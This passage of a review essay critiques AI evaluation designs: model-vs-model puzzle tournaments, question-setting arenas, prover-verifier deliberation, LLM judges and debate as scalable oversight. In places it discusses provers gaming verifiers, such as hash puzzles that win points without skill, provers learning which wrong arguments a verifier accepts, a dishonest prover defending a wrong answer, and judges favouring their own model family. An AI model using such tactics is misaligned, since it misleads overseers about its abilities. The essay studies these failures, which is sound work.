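A draw counts as half a win for each side, and a computer looks for the ratings that make the observed results most likely. If there are only two models, and A wins four of their six duels, draws one and loses one, A has 4.5 wins out of six, or 75%. The rating gap that predicts 75% is $400\log_{10}(0.75/0.25)$, about 191 points. A gap of 100 points predicts 64%, and a gap of 400 predicts 91%.

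Only the differences between ratings matter, so Henniger and Poesia fix Claude Haiku 4.5's rating at 1000. GPT-5.5's rating of 1445 means that it should take about 93% of the wins against Haiku. A pass in MERLIN-BENCH corresponds to a particular problem that a model can solve, but a rating doesn't. If every model in the pool improved equally, the ratings would not change.

Every entrant in this tournament played every other equally often, so the Elo ratings rank the models in the same order as their total wins, with draws counted as half a win. The Elo formula affects only the gaps between ratings.

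### The tournament

The current version of the study has 18 entrants. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, entered twice, once with their reasoning effort set to low. Each pair met six times, which makes 918 duels. Each duel had 14 rounds, and each entrant proposed 714 puzzles. The tournament cost $2,348 in model fees.

The table shows the results of these puzzles for half of the entrants. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is each entrant's total points minus its opponents' points over its 102 duels.

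| Entrant | Stumped the opponent | Opponent solved it | Own solution failed | Share of opponents' valid puzzles it solved | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 431 | 239 | 44 | 98.9% | +641 |
| GPT-5.5 | 273 | 372 | 69 | 97.6% | +412 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 205 | 483 | 26 | 88.2% | +371 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 241 | 398 | 75 | 85.7% | +314 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 678 | 23 | 69.5% | +2 |
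| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 261 | 370 | 72.9% | −225 |
| GPT-5.5, low effort | 68 | 172 | 474 | 89.3% | −240 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 4 | 32 | 678 | 53.4% | −790 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 179 | 534 | 20.8% | −914 |

GPT-5.4 finished first, about 300 Elo points ahead of GPT-5.5. When Henniger and Poesia resampled the results 1,000 times, GPT-5.4 stayed first and GPT-5.5 second in 97% of the samples. The middle of the ranking is less certain. GPT-4o, a baseline without a reasoning mode, was in the bottom three. Henniger and Poesia also ranked the entrants separately in each of the tournament's three repetitions. The three rankings agreed closely (rank correlation 0.95), so a third of the budget would have given nearly the same order.

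Good solvers tended to be good proposers (rank correlation 0.81), but proposers succeeded much less often than solvers, winning only 16.3% of all rounds. GPT-5.5 won 38.2% of its rounds as proposer and solved 97.6% of the valid puzzles it faced.

Henniger and Poesia conclude that creating good puzzles is substantially harder than solving them. That may be true, but these rates are weak evidence for it. Every valid puzzle counts as a success for either the proposer or the solver and a failure for the other, so adding better solvers to the pool would lower every proposer's win rate without making any model worse at writing puzzles. The comparison is also uneven for GPT-5.5, because most of the puzzles it solved came from weaker models.

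### Proposers who fail their own puzzles

Across the tournament, 28.2% of the puzzles came with a sample solution that didn't work. Many of the errors were in arithmetic. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly recalled the theory behind Fermat's 1657 challenge to find large whole numbers with $u^2-61v^2=1$, but got a long multiplication wrong. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a five-line encryption puzzle and lost the round because, according to Henniger and Poesia, it couldn't do the exponentiation unaided. An agent that could run Python, as the agents in MERLIN-BENCH can, would have caught nearly all of these errors by testing its puzzles before submitting them. The failure rate therefore measures how well the models calculate and check their work without tools.

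Proposing puzzles also explains most of the difference between the two GPT-5.5 entries. GPT-5.5 is rated 1445 and the low-effort entry 739, so by the Elo formula the low-effort entry should get less than 2% of the wins between them. It solved 89.3% of puzzles, close to GPT-5.5's 97.6%, but its own sample solutions failed 66.4% of the time, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.5. Of the 652 net points between the two entries, 610 came from the rounds in which they were proposing.

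Low-effort GPT-5.5 finished well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker solver that wrote easy puzzles and got the answers right, though its puzzles almost never stumped anyone. GPT-5.5 could have avoided most of its 474 lost points by doing the same, but the instructions tell the proposer to make the puzzle as hard as it can and also warn it about the penalty. The rating therefore depends partly on how a model balances these two instructions. An evaluator who wants to know which model reasons better should probably look at the solver column before the Elo rating.

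The proposer also sees the earlier rounds of the duel and can adjust the difficulty. Opponents solved 594 of the 918 puzzles in the opening round and 490 in the last. Henniger and Poesia treat the drop as a sign that proposers learn to write harder puzzles. But an increase in valid puzzles that the opponent failed to solve accounts for only 57 of the 104 fewer solved puzzles. The other 47 come from an increase in failed sample solutions. Better evidence comes from three other solvers that attempted all the valid puzzles outside the duels. Their success rates also fell, by between 0.33 and 0.81 percentage points per round of the duel.

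### Agreement with other benchmarks

To check whether the ratings track anything outside the game, Henniger and Poesia compared them with scores on benchmarks that people wrote.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Models compared | Rank correlation with Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | Hard questions from academic experts | 14 | 0.69 | 0.26 to 0.91 |
| ARC-AGI | Abstract pattern puzzles | 13 | 0.84 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
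| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 17 | 0.77 | 0.42 to 0.93 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | 14 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.90 |

The intervals are wide because there are so few models. Henniger and Poesia tested 15 correlations and applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard for each result when one runs many tests. Five of the correlations are not significant in their adjusted figures, although they report that all 15 are. The five include the correlations between the overall Elo rating and both HLE ($p=0.098$) and SWE-Bench Pro ($p=0.057$). All 15 pass a milder correction.

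The correlations are probably real, but they aren't very informative, because the pool runs from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and almost any sensible test would put those two in the right order. The claim that duels still separate models that other benchmarks can't is more interesting. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have nearly the same scores on HLE and GPQA Diamond but are 300 points apart in the duels. Whether this gap reflects a real difference in reasoning depends on how GPT-5.4 stumped its opponents.

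### Puzzles that are cheap to make and hard to solve

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any input into a string of fixed length. Computing the string is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable input from it. A proposer with a computer could pick a random 30-digit number, compute its hash, and ask for an input with the same hash. The puzzle is valid, no opponent will solve it, and making it requires no skill. If both players did this in every round, every duel would be a draw and the ratings would not measure the players' abilities.

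The instructions to the proposers don't forbid such puzzles, and the strongest proposers use related ones. Henniger and Poesia say these proposers favor hashes and ciphers. Hashing was the most common topic in GPT-5.4's puzzles, appearing in 48.3% of them, and cryptography appeared in 50.7% of GPT-5.5's. The three outside solvers solved 45% of cryptography puzzles and 36% of those that used a keyed hash, compared with 93% of those about perfect squares.

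The proposers must work without a computer, which seems to hold this back. Computing SHA-256 by hand for a new secret means getting thousands of small steps right, so it's easier to use a hash whose input is already public. GPT-5.5 built one puzzle from the first block of the Bitcoin ledger. The solver had to find a number that would take up to $2^{32}$ tries, about 4.3 billion, without already knowing it. Claude Opus 4.7 remembered the number. This protection is accidental and would disappear if the players could run code.

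Henniger and Poesia compared how often each proposer stumped its opponents with how often the three outside solvers failed on its puzzles, and found almost perfect agreement (rank correlation 0.99 for the solvers' average). So the puzzles are hard in general, not just for one opponent. But a hash puzzle would be hard for everyone too, so this check can't distinguish a puzzle that demands good reasoning from one that hides a secret. The outside solvers' results on GPT-5.4's valid puzzles are more helpful. Two solvers solved about a third of them and the other solved 2%, so at least those puzzles could be solved by models other than the proposer.

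They also gave each proposer its own puzzles again, without its notes. Of all valid puzzles, 95.0% were solved by either the original opponent or the proposer on this second attempt. But the opponent had solved most of these in the duel, so they were already known to be solvable. Of the 2,090 puzzles that won a point for the proposer, the proposers could solve about 77% again. For the remaining 23%, the only evidence that anyone could solve them is the proposer's own sample solution.

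If proposers got credit for stumping an opponent only when they could also solve the puzzle again from scratch, GPT-5.4 would keep 332 of its 431 winning puzzles, GPT-5.5 would keep 254 of 273, Gemini 3.1 Pro 195 of 241, and Claude Opus 4.8 131 of 205. The four would rank in the same order as proposers, but GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.5 would shrink by about half, from 158 puzzles to 78. The rule could still give undeserved credit, because a model that needs a secret to solve its puzzle may well think of the same one twice.

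### Setters who answer their own questions

An earlier design, *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), builds this safeguard into the game. In each round, every model sets a question by writing a piece of code whose output the models must predict. Running the code gives the right answer. All the models, including the one that set the question, then choose from four options. They answer each question repeatedly, with new wrong options and a new order each time, until the estimate of their accuracy is stable. The ranking depends only on how well they answer.

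Here the setter doesn't have to prove anything, because the computer works out the answer, and the setter gets no separate credit for stumping others. If it asks for the hash of a long text, it will have to guess like everyone else, and the result will be close to a draw. A hard question helps the setter only if the setter can answer it better than its rivals. Gould and colleagues also reject a question that is too similar to one the same model has already set, so a model can't use one trick 50 times. The Token Games only asks the proposer not to repeat earlier puzzles.

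Gould and colleagues played this game with six models, the strongest of which was Claude Sonnet 4, to test whether models can write questions that favour themselves. They report that all of them can, counting only questions on which the setter itself scored above 55%. That filter produces part of the result, because it selects the questions that happened to suit the setter. Claude Haiku 3.5 had no questions left after filtering, because it didn't score above 55% on any of its own.

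More usefully, they found that questions set by four weaker models separated Sonnet 3.5 from Sonnet 4, and that the ranking hardly changed when the stronger models also set questions. An evaluator could therefore rank a new model using questions from older ones, provided that a program supplies the answers. This can only work while the new model still gets some of the questions wrong. The sample is also small, with six models from two years of releases. The game excludes models that can run code, since they would get the answer by running the question.

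### Questions that only another model can check

Both designs are limited to problems that a computer can check. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) has models test each other on a wider range of subjects, from logic to the humanities, but gives up the program verifier to do so. The questioner submits a question, a reference answer and a procedure for checking it. A panel of three models that aren't competing, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM 5.2, reviews the submission, and the opponent sees the question only if all three accept it. The panel then grades the opponent's answer by majority vote.

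The questioner loses a point if the panel rejects its question and gains up to one if the opponent gets a valid question wrong. The opponent earns a point for a correct answer. To discourage questioners from exploiting a single weakness, their later successes in the same subject earn less, except in the last two of the ten rounds.

Chen and colleagues ran 3,600 rounds between ten models. GPT-5.5 was best in both roles. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 91.3% of the questions it was given but came last as a questioner, because the panel rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote. Some of the rejected submissions contained calculations that contradicted the reference answer. In others, the model had found a flaw while checking and corrected its reasoning but not the question. Like the failed sample solutions in the duels, this suggests that a model may answer others' questions well and still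 make careless mistakes in its own.

A rejection by the panel is weaker evidence that a question is flawed than a failed sample solution in Python. One judge's mistaken objection is enough to reject a sound question, and the panel may reject a question only because it is too hard for the judges. Chen and colleagues expect the questions to get harder as the contestants improve, but the judges will have to improve too.

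Wrong reference answers that the panel misses could distort the results more. Questioners stumped their opponents in only about 10% of rounds, or about 360 times. The panel admitted about 3,000 questions. If 3% of these had a wrong reference answer and the opponent lost the point for answering correctly, about 90 of the 360 successes would be false. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't had experts or software audit the panel's decisions, so nobody knows the actual rate.

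They do have evidence that the successes reveal something lasting. Once a model had failed in a subject, it failed on 18.3% of later questions in that subject from other questioners, compared with 3.6% where it had no earlier failure. They take this as a sign of weaknesses specific to particular models. However, the same kind of pattern would appear without such weaknesses, because weak models fail more often in every subject and every model fails more often in hard subjects.

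LivingArena's ratings agree only modestly with other rankings of the same ten models. The rank correlation is 0.31 with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 0.41 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that their test measures something the others miss, while Henniger and Poesia take their own higher correlations as a sign that duels measure reasoning. Both high and low correlations can thus be presented as support for a test. Neither study tests whether skill at setting questions predicts something else, such as how well a model finds errors in another model's work. Such evidence would be needed to tell whether that skill is a distinct ability worth measuring.

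## Using a language model as the verifier

LivingArena needed a panel of models because no program can grade an answer in the humanities. Nor can a program grade answers to most questions people ask language models, such as whether a diagnosis fits the symptoms or whether an explanation of a chemical reaction is coherent. An evaluator can still use a prover-verifier game on such questions, with a language model as the verifier.

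Acceptance is weaker evidence when the verifier is a language model, because nobody has proved a bound on a language model's soundness error. An evaluator can only count how often the verifier accepted wrong claims from particular provers on particular questions, and another prover may fool it more often. The verifier may also reject a correct claim because it misread the argument or never learned a fact that the argument depends on.

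### How a deliberation runs

*Trust but Verify* tests a version called prover-verifier deliberation on multiple-choice questions.

1. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with a one-sentence statement, three to five sub-claims that the verifier can check separately, and a short paragraph of reasoning.
2. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges. It should reject if it finds a factual error, a logical flaw or a contradiction. To challenge, it picks the weakest sub-claim and asks one question about it.
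3. After a challenge, the prover defends that sub-claim and may change its answer. The verifier then decides again.
4. If the verifier has neither accepted nor rejected by its twelfth turn, the attempt counts as a rejection.
5. Some versions allow up to six attempts and give the prover a summary of the failed ones. If no attempt succeeds, the most common answer across the attempts becomes the final answer.

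The system treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it, a signal called "accept with no change". A prover that switches answers under questioning was presumably uncertain, so its new answer doesn't qualify even if the verifier accepts it.

In one published example, the question was how to design a quick test for a new retrovirus. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the option that begins by sequencing a DNA copy of the virus's RNA. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, asked why the copy was necessary when modern machines can read RNA directly. Sonnet replied that copying first is the validated procedure for clinical kits, and Haiku accepted. The answer was correct, but Haiku had no source on clinical procedure to consult, so it had to rely on its own knowledge and on how convincing the reply was. A prover defending a wrong answer could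 give the same kind of reply.

### Results on GPQA Diamond

The main experiment used the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. Coverage is the share of questions on which a method signals confidence, and precision is the share of those questions that it answers correctly.

| Method | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy on the other questions | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation, Sonnet 4.6 with Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | about 3 |
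| Same pair, verifier told to challenge by default | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | about 6 |
| Deliberation, GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | about 3 |
| Deliberation, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | about 4 |
| Sonnet playing both roles in one call | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% | 1 |
| Self-consistency, Sonnet | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 8 |
| Multi-agent debate, Sonnet | 95% | 85.7% | 33.3% | 9 |
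| Reflexion, Sonnet | 93% | 82.6% | 78.6% | about 2.5 |

The first row is less certain than it looks, because an appendix to *Trust but Verify* reports 93.5% precision at 54.5% coverage for the same pair. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses the appendix figures. Haiku accepted about 152 answers in the first row's run and 108 in the appendix run. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, so a setting or a model version may have changed. An evaluator who used the acceptance rate as Sonnet's score would have reported 77% or 55%, depending on the run.

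The effect of more questioning also differed between runs. Telling Haiku to challenge by default raised precision by almost six points in the main results, but in the appendix, requiring at least one challenge lowered it from 93.5% to 91.1%.

A verifier can have high precision without being good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 94.4% of the questions correctly, so almost any selection of its answers would have high precision, and most of the answers Flash-Lite didn't accept were right too. In chemistry, GPT-5.4-mini accepted only about 15 of the 93 answers. All of these were correct, which *Trust but Verify* takes as a sign that a small model can spot broken derivations without knowing the subject well, but more than half of the other answers were also correct.

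### Questioning compared with asking again

The last three rows of the table show other ways to decide which answers to trust. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question eight times, and the answer is trusted if all eight agree. In this version of multi-agent debate, which has no judge, three copies of the model see each other's answers and revise their own over two rounds, and agreement between them counts as confidence. In Reflexion, the model criticises and redoes its own answer, which is trusted if it stays the same throughout.

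Debate and Reflexion signalled confidence on more than nine questions in ten, so they filtered out very little. Self-consistency was the strongest competitor, with higher coverage and precision than the challenge-by-default version of deliberation, but it used two more calls per question. Standard deliberation uses less compute than self-consistency because it needs three calls instead of eight, and some of them go to a smaller model. But *Trust but Verify* tested self-consistency only with eight samples. A test with three samples, which would have used about as much compute as a deliberation, would help readers choose between the methods.

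The paper argues that the two methods measure different things: self-consistency shows whether a model repeats its answer, and deliberation shows whether its argument holds up under questioning. The results support this only in part. The eight samples agreed on 142 questions. The challenge-by-default verifier accepted 107 of these, and 96.3% of those answers were right. On the 35 it didn't accept, self-consistency was right only 77.1% of the time, so the verifier's verdict was informative. On the 56 questions where the samples disagreed, the prover was right about equally often whether the verifier accepted its answer (59.1% of 22) or not (58.8% of 34). The numbers of questions are small, but the results suggest that deliberation works mainly as a second filter on answers the model already gives consistently.

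The one-call version tests whether a separate verifier is necessary. When Sonnet wrote both sides of the dialogue in one response, it always accepted its own answer unless the instructions required a challenge first. With that requirement, precision was 83.9%, nearly the same as with Haiku as the verifier. *Trust but Verify* suggests that breaking an answer into sub-claims helps even without a second model. The evidence for this is thin, because Sonnet answered 78.8% of all questions correctly in this version, so accepting every answer would have been almost as precise. The separate verifier did make a difference to the withheld answers, 52.2% of which were correct, compared with 70.3% in the one-call version.

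The appendix also includes a run labelled "self-play", which had 94.4% precision at 63.1% coverage, slightly better than the Haiku run beside it. If the label means that Sonnet played both roles in separate conversations, separating the conversations may matter more than using a different model.

### When the verifier is out of its depth

Humanity's Last Exam is much harder than GPQA Diamond. On 513 of its multiple-choice questions, Sonnet answered 20.1% correctly, and only 15.2% of the answers that Haiku accepted without a change were right. The accepted answers were 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the others. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenges claims it partly understands and accepts those it can't evaluate at all, which is plausible but untested. The difference is also uncertain, since *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives an interval from −13.9 to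 +0.1 points. Still, the run shows that Haiku's acceptance wasn't useful evidence that an answer was right.

A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, did better. The answers the verifier accepted were right 59.0% of the time, and the others 31.0%. The verdict was informative, but about two in five accepted answers were still wrong. For a third pair, Claude Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6, the first paper reports a gap of 4.3 points between these two rates. The second paper says the gap can't be computed because the records don't show when the prover changed its answer.

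Users can't compute the gap without knowing which answers are correct. A collapsed gap therefore can't warn them that the verifier has reached its limit when they have no answer key, although *Trust but Verify* claims it can. Without a key, a user would have seen only that Haiku accepted 31% of the answers, and could easily have mistaken this for caution.

### Correcting a score for the verifier's mistakes

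Suppose an evaluator wants to know the share $p$ of a prover's claims that are correct, but observes only the acceptance rate $a$. Let $e_c$ be the share of correct claims that the verifier rejects and $e_s$ the share of wrong claims that it accepts. Unlike the soundness error, $e_s$ is an average over the claims of a particular prover, so it sets no limit on what another prover could achieve. Accepted claims are either correct claims that the verifier recognised or wrong claims that it missed:

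$$a = p(1-e_c) + (1-p)\,e_s = e_s + p\,(1-e_c-e_s).$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{a-e_s}{1-e_c-e_s}.$$

If the verifier accepts 60% of the claims, rejects 10% of correct ones and accepts 20% of wrong ones, then $p=0.40/0.70$, or about 0.57. Out of 100 claims, about 57 are correct and the verifier accepts 51 of them. It also accepts 9 of the 43 wrong ones, which brings the total to 60.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and show that the uncorrected score is too high when $p$ is below $e_s/(e_s+e_c)$ and too low when $p$ is above it. In the example this threshold is two thirds. The verifier therefore overrates weak provers and underrates strong ones, and a true difference of 10 points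 between two provers is measured as 7.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives counts that show how large the distortion can be. In this table, "accepted" means accepted unchanged, and all percentages refer to the prover's initial answers.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Accepted | Actually correct | Wrong answers accepted ($e_s$) | Correct answers not accepted ($e_c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
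| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 54.5% | 76.3% | 14.9% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 77.3% | 4.4% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 56.6% | 96.0% | 3 of 8 | 42.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 30.8% | 18.7% | 32.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52.2% | 41.9% | 36.9% | 26.5% |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate on GPQA Diamond, yet Sonnet's acceptance rate was 12 points higher because its verifier was less strict. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly 20 points more accurate than Sonnet, and its acceptance rate was only 2 points higher. Correcting each row's acceptance rate with its own error rates would give the exact accuracy, but only because both come from the same answers. Correcting GPT-5.4's acceptance rate with Haiku's error rates gives 54%, when its true accuracy is 77%.

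The denominator, $1-e_c-e_s$, measures how well the verifier distinguishes correct claims from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the claims are correct. For Haiku on Humanity's Last Exam it is −0.07, so a one-point rise in the acceptance rate lowers the estimate by about 14 points, when it should raise it.

Estimating the error rates takes a calibration set of claims that people have already marked correct or wrong. For a judge with $e_c=0.1$ and $e_s=0.3$, Lee and colleagues calculate that it can take about 200 claims to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 points. People could instead use those 200 judgements to grade a sample of the prover's answers directly. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that, even in the most favourable case, a judge with equal error rates must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction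 gives a more precise estimate than direct grading. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough.

The correction therefore requires part of the answer key that the game was supposed to replace. It can save work if people can mark a few hundred claims and the evaluator has many thousands. If nobody can mark claims at the difficulty of interest, the evaluator has to use error rates measured on easier questions, and the two rows for Sonnet and Haiku show how risky that is.

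### When the verifier's errors depend on the prover

Lee and colleagues assume that the verifier's error rates depend only on whether a claim is correct, not on which model made it. If this holds, an evaluator could calibrate a verifier once and use it to score many provers.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut with two small models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as judge, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and dividing by a small denominator magnified the error. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64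 to +53 points. A different estimator, which uses the judge's scores only to refine the human-graded average, ranked the models correctly but estimated a gap about three times the true one.

Neither of these models had adapted to its judge. A prover that learns which wrong arguments the verifier accepts can raise $e_s$. Suppose the prover in the earlier example still gets 57% of its claims right, but the verifier now accepts 50% of its wrong ones instead of 20%. The acceptance rate rises from 60% to 73%. If the evaluator still uses the old error rates, the corrected score rises from 57% to 76%, although the prover hasn't become any more capable. The evaluator can't detect this from the acceptance rate, since a real improvement could raise it by the same amount. A program verifier avoids the problem because its soundness error covers every strategy the prover could learn.

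Retries can have a similar effect without any learning, because they give the verifier several chances to accept a wrong answer. In the appendix runs of *Trust but Verify*, allowing retries raised the number of correct answers accepted from 101 to 140, but also raised the number of wrong answers accepted from 7 to 18.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes a limited test with a dishonest prover. Sonnet was told the correct answer and had to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs, and in 9.1% when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 14.9% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, but this doesn't show that dishonesty is easier to catch, because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty. Honest mistakes occur mostly on questions that are hard for Sonnet, and probably for Haiku too, while the assigned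 wrong answers covered easy questions as well. Sonnet also could not learn from Haiku's verdicts across runs, so the test provides little evidence about a prover trained against its verifier.

### How well model judges detect errors

Using a language model as the verifier depends on checking being easier than solving. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests this on difficult mathematics by having three models judge the individual steps of their own solutions. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. However, a judge that approved every step would make the two shares equal, because it would be correct on exactly the steps that were right. The result therefore shows that the models did better than approving everything, but not that they caught most of the errors.

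In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check their own and each other's answers to problems with known answers. The models recognised correct answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones. How well they detected wrong answers depended mainly on which model had written them, and stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect. If that still holds, $e_s$ rises with the prover's ability, and an evaluator who calibrates a verifier on an older model will overrate a newer model. However, the models tested were GPT-4o and others with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters, all well behind current systems.

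More recent tests still find errors in both directions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, compared model judges with human graders on proofs from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 made significant errors and gave some models higher marks than the human graders did. The paper also reports that models frequently claim to prove false statements, so a verifier will receive many wrong claims even from provers that aren't trying to deceive it.

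A model can also write a program that does the checking. The program's verdicts are repeatable, but a mistake in the code can still make them wrong. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote such programs for tasks carried out by AI agents. The programs rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra ranked first overall. On one type of task, the checkers written by GPT-5.6 Sol let through no attempts to cheat, but they also accepted only 23% of valid solutions. An acceptance rate based on such a strict checker would greatly understate what the prover can do.

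### Separating the prover from the verifier

An acceptance rate depends on both the prover and the verifier. Both models change from one GPQA Diamond pair to the next, so the three pairs' scores can't show which model is responsible for a difference. *Trust but Verify* also compares two verifiers for the same prover, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between accepted and other answers was 6.6 points with Flash-Lite and 17.3 points with GPT-5.5-pro, but the GPT-5.5-pro version also allowed six attempts instead of one. It averaged 14.3 rounds per question, more than the 12 that fit into one attempt, so retries must have been common. They may have widened the gap as much as the new verifier did.

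A better design tests every prover with every verifier. Suppose X gets 60% of its claims right and Y gets 70%. Verifier V rejects 10% of correct claims and accepts 20% of wrong ones, while the stricter W rejects 40% and accepts 5%. The acceptance rates are then:

| | Verifier V | Verifier W |
|---|---|---|
| Prover X | 62% | 38% |
| Prover Y | 69% | 43.5% |

In the full grid, Y leads under both verifiers, but an evaluator who tested only X with V and Y with W would conclude that X is far better. If V comes from the same developer as X and accepts half of X's wrong claims, X's score with V rises to 74%, so X leads under V and trails under W. The evaluator can infer from this disagreement that at least one verifier treats the two provers differently.

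Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found such favouritism in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a study of 37 models from several families that included a grid of this kind. Verifiers that were better at solving problems accepted wrong answers from themselves and their own family more often, and wrong answers from other families slightly less often. Filtering answers through a verifier also improved accuracy most when the verifier and the model that wrote the answers came from different families. In the GPQA Diamond results, both models in each of the three pairs come from the same developer, which may have made the verifiers more lenient than outside ones would have been.

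In *LemmaBench* (2026), three models wrote proofs of lemmas taken from research mathematics, and three models judged them. The judges' opinions differed, but all of them placed GPT-5 first, so the ranking is better supported than any of the acceptance rates. The judges could still share a bias. If the mistakes of strong provers are harder for every judge to see, as Zhou and colleagues found, then all the judges will overrate the same prover and still agree with each other. To detect this, people have to grade a separate sample of accepted and rejected claims from each prover.

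## Adding a second prover

When Haiku questioned Sonnet about the retrovirus test, it had to find any weakness in the answer by itself. In a debate, a second prover argues for a different answer and points out weaknesses in the first prover's answer. The judge picks the winner, so each debater gains by exposing errors that the judge would have missed. Irving and colleagues hoped this would make honesty the best strategy, since a false claim gives the opponent something to attack.

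Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that the experimenter assigns. The judge can ask questions, but there is no opposing model to point out what the consultant leaves out. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%.

Debaters have a weaker incentive to win in most experiments than in the original proposal. They are usually ordinary models that have not been trained to win debates, and the experimenter just tells each one which side to defend. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, required each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise converge on the same position.

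### Debates about a hidden story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two debaters a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and a question about it with two possible answers. The judge saw the question and the answers but not the story. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time. They could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text. A consultant had 300 words per round, so the total length was the same as in a debate.

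| How the judge decides | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without the story | 48% | 60% |
| After a consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| After a debate | 76% | 88% |
| Alone, with the story | 92.5% | not tested |

In consultancy, the model judges did little better than if they had always agreed with the consultant. Debate helped both model and human judges, and also made the human judges' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. When Khan and colleagues kept only the human debate verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and 94% of the verdicts on them were right. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference. Most of their mistakes after a debate happened because the debater defending the correct answer made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations.

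Khan and colleagues warn that without the quotations, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### When the judge has all the evidence

Khan's judges lacked information, so debate could help them just by showing them passages from the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps judges who lack ability. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic and science questions for which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, acted as judges.

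Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. The results were much weaker when debate was compared with letting the judge answer alone. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate ($p=0.037$), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. When an article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but letting the judge read the article helped more.

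Kenton and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people who rely on a model's advice, mentions a published critique of assigned consultancy and uses open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. On Kenton's text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, the model chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored the same. Open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other must oppose it, made judges much better at noticing a wrong choice, but they also rejected more right ones. On these questions, the strongest judge was about as accurate in open debate as in open consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

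More recent experiments give the second model more freedom. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a proposer writes a solution, a critic is free to agree or disagree with it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. The last column of the table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's score compared with open consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

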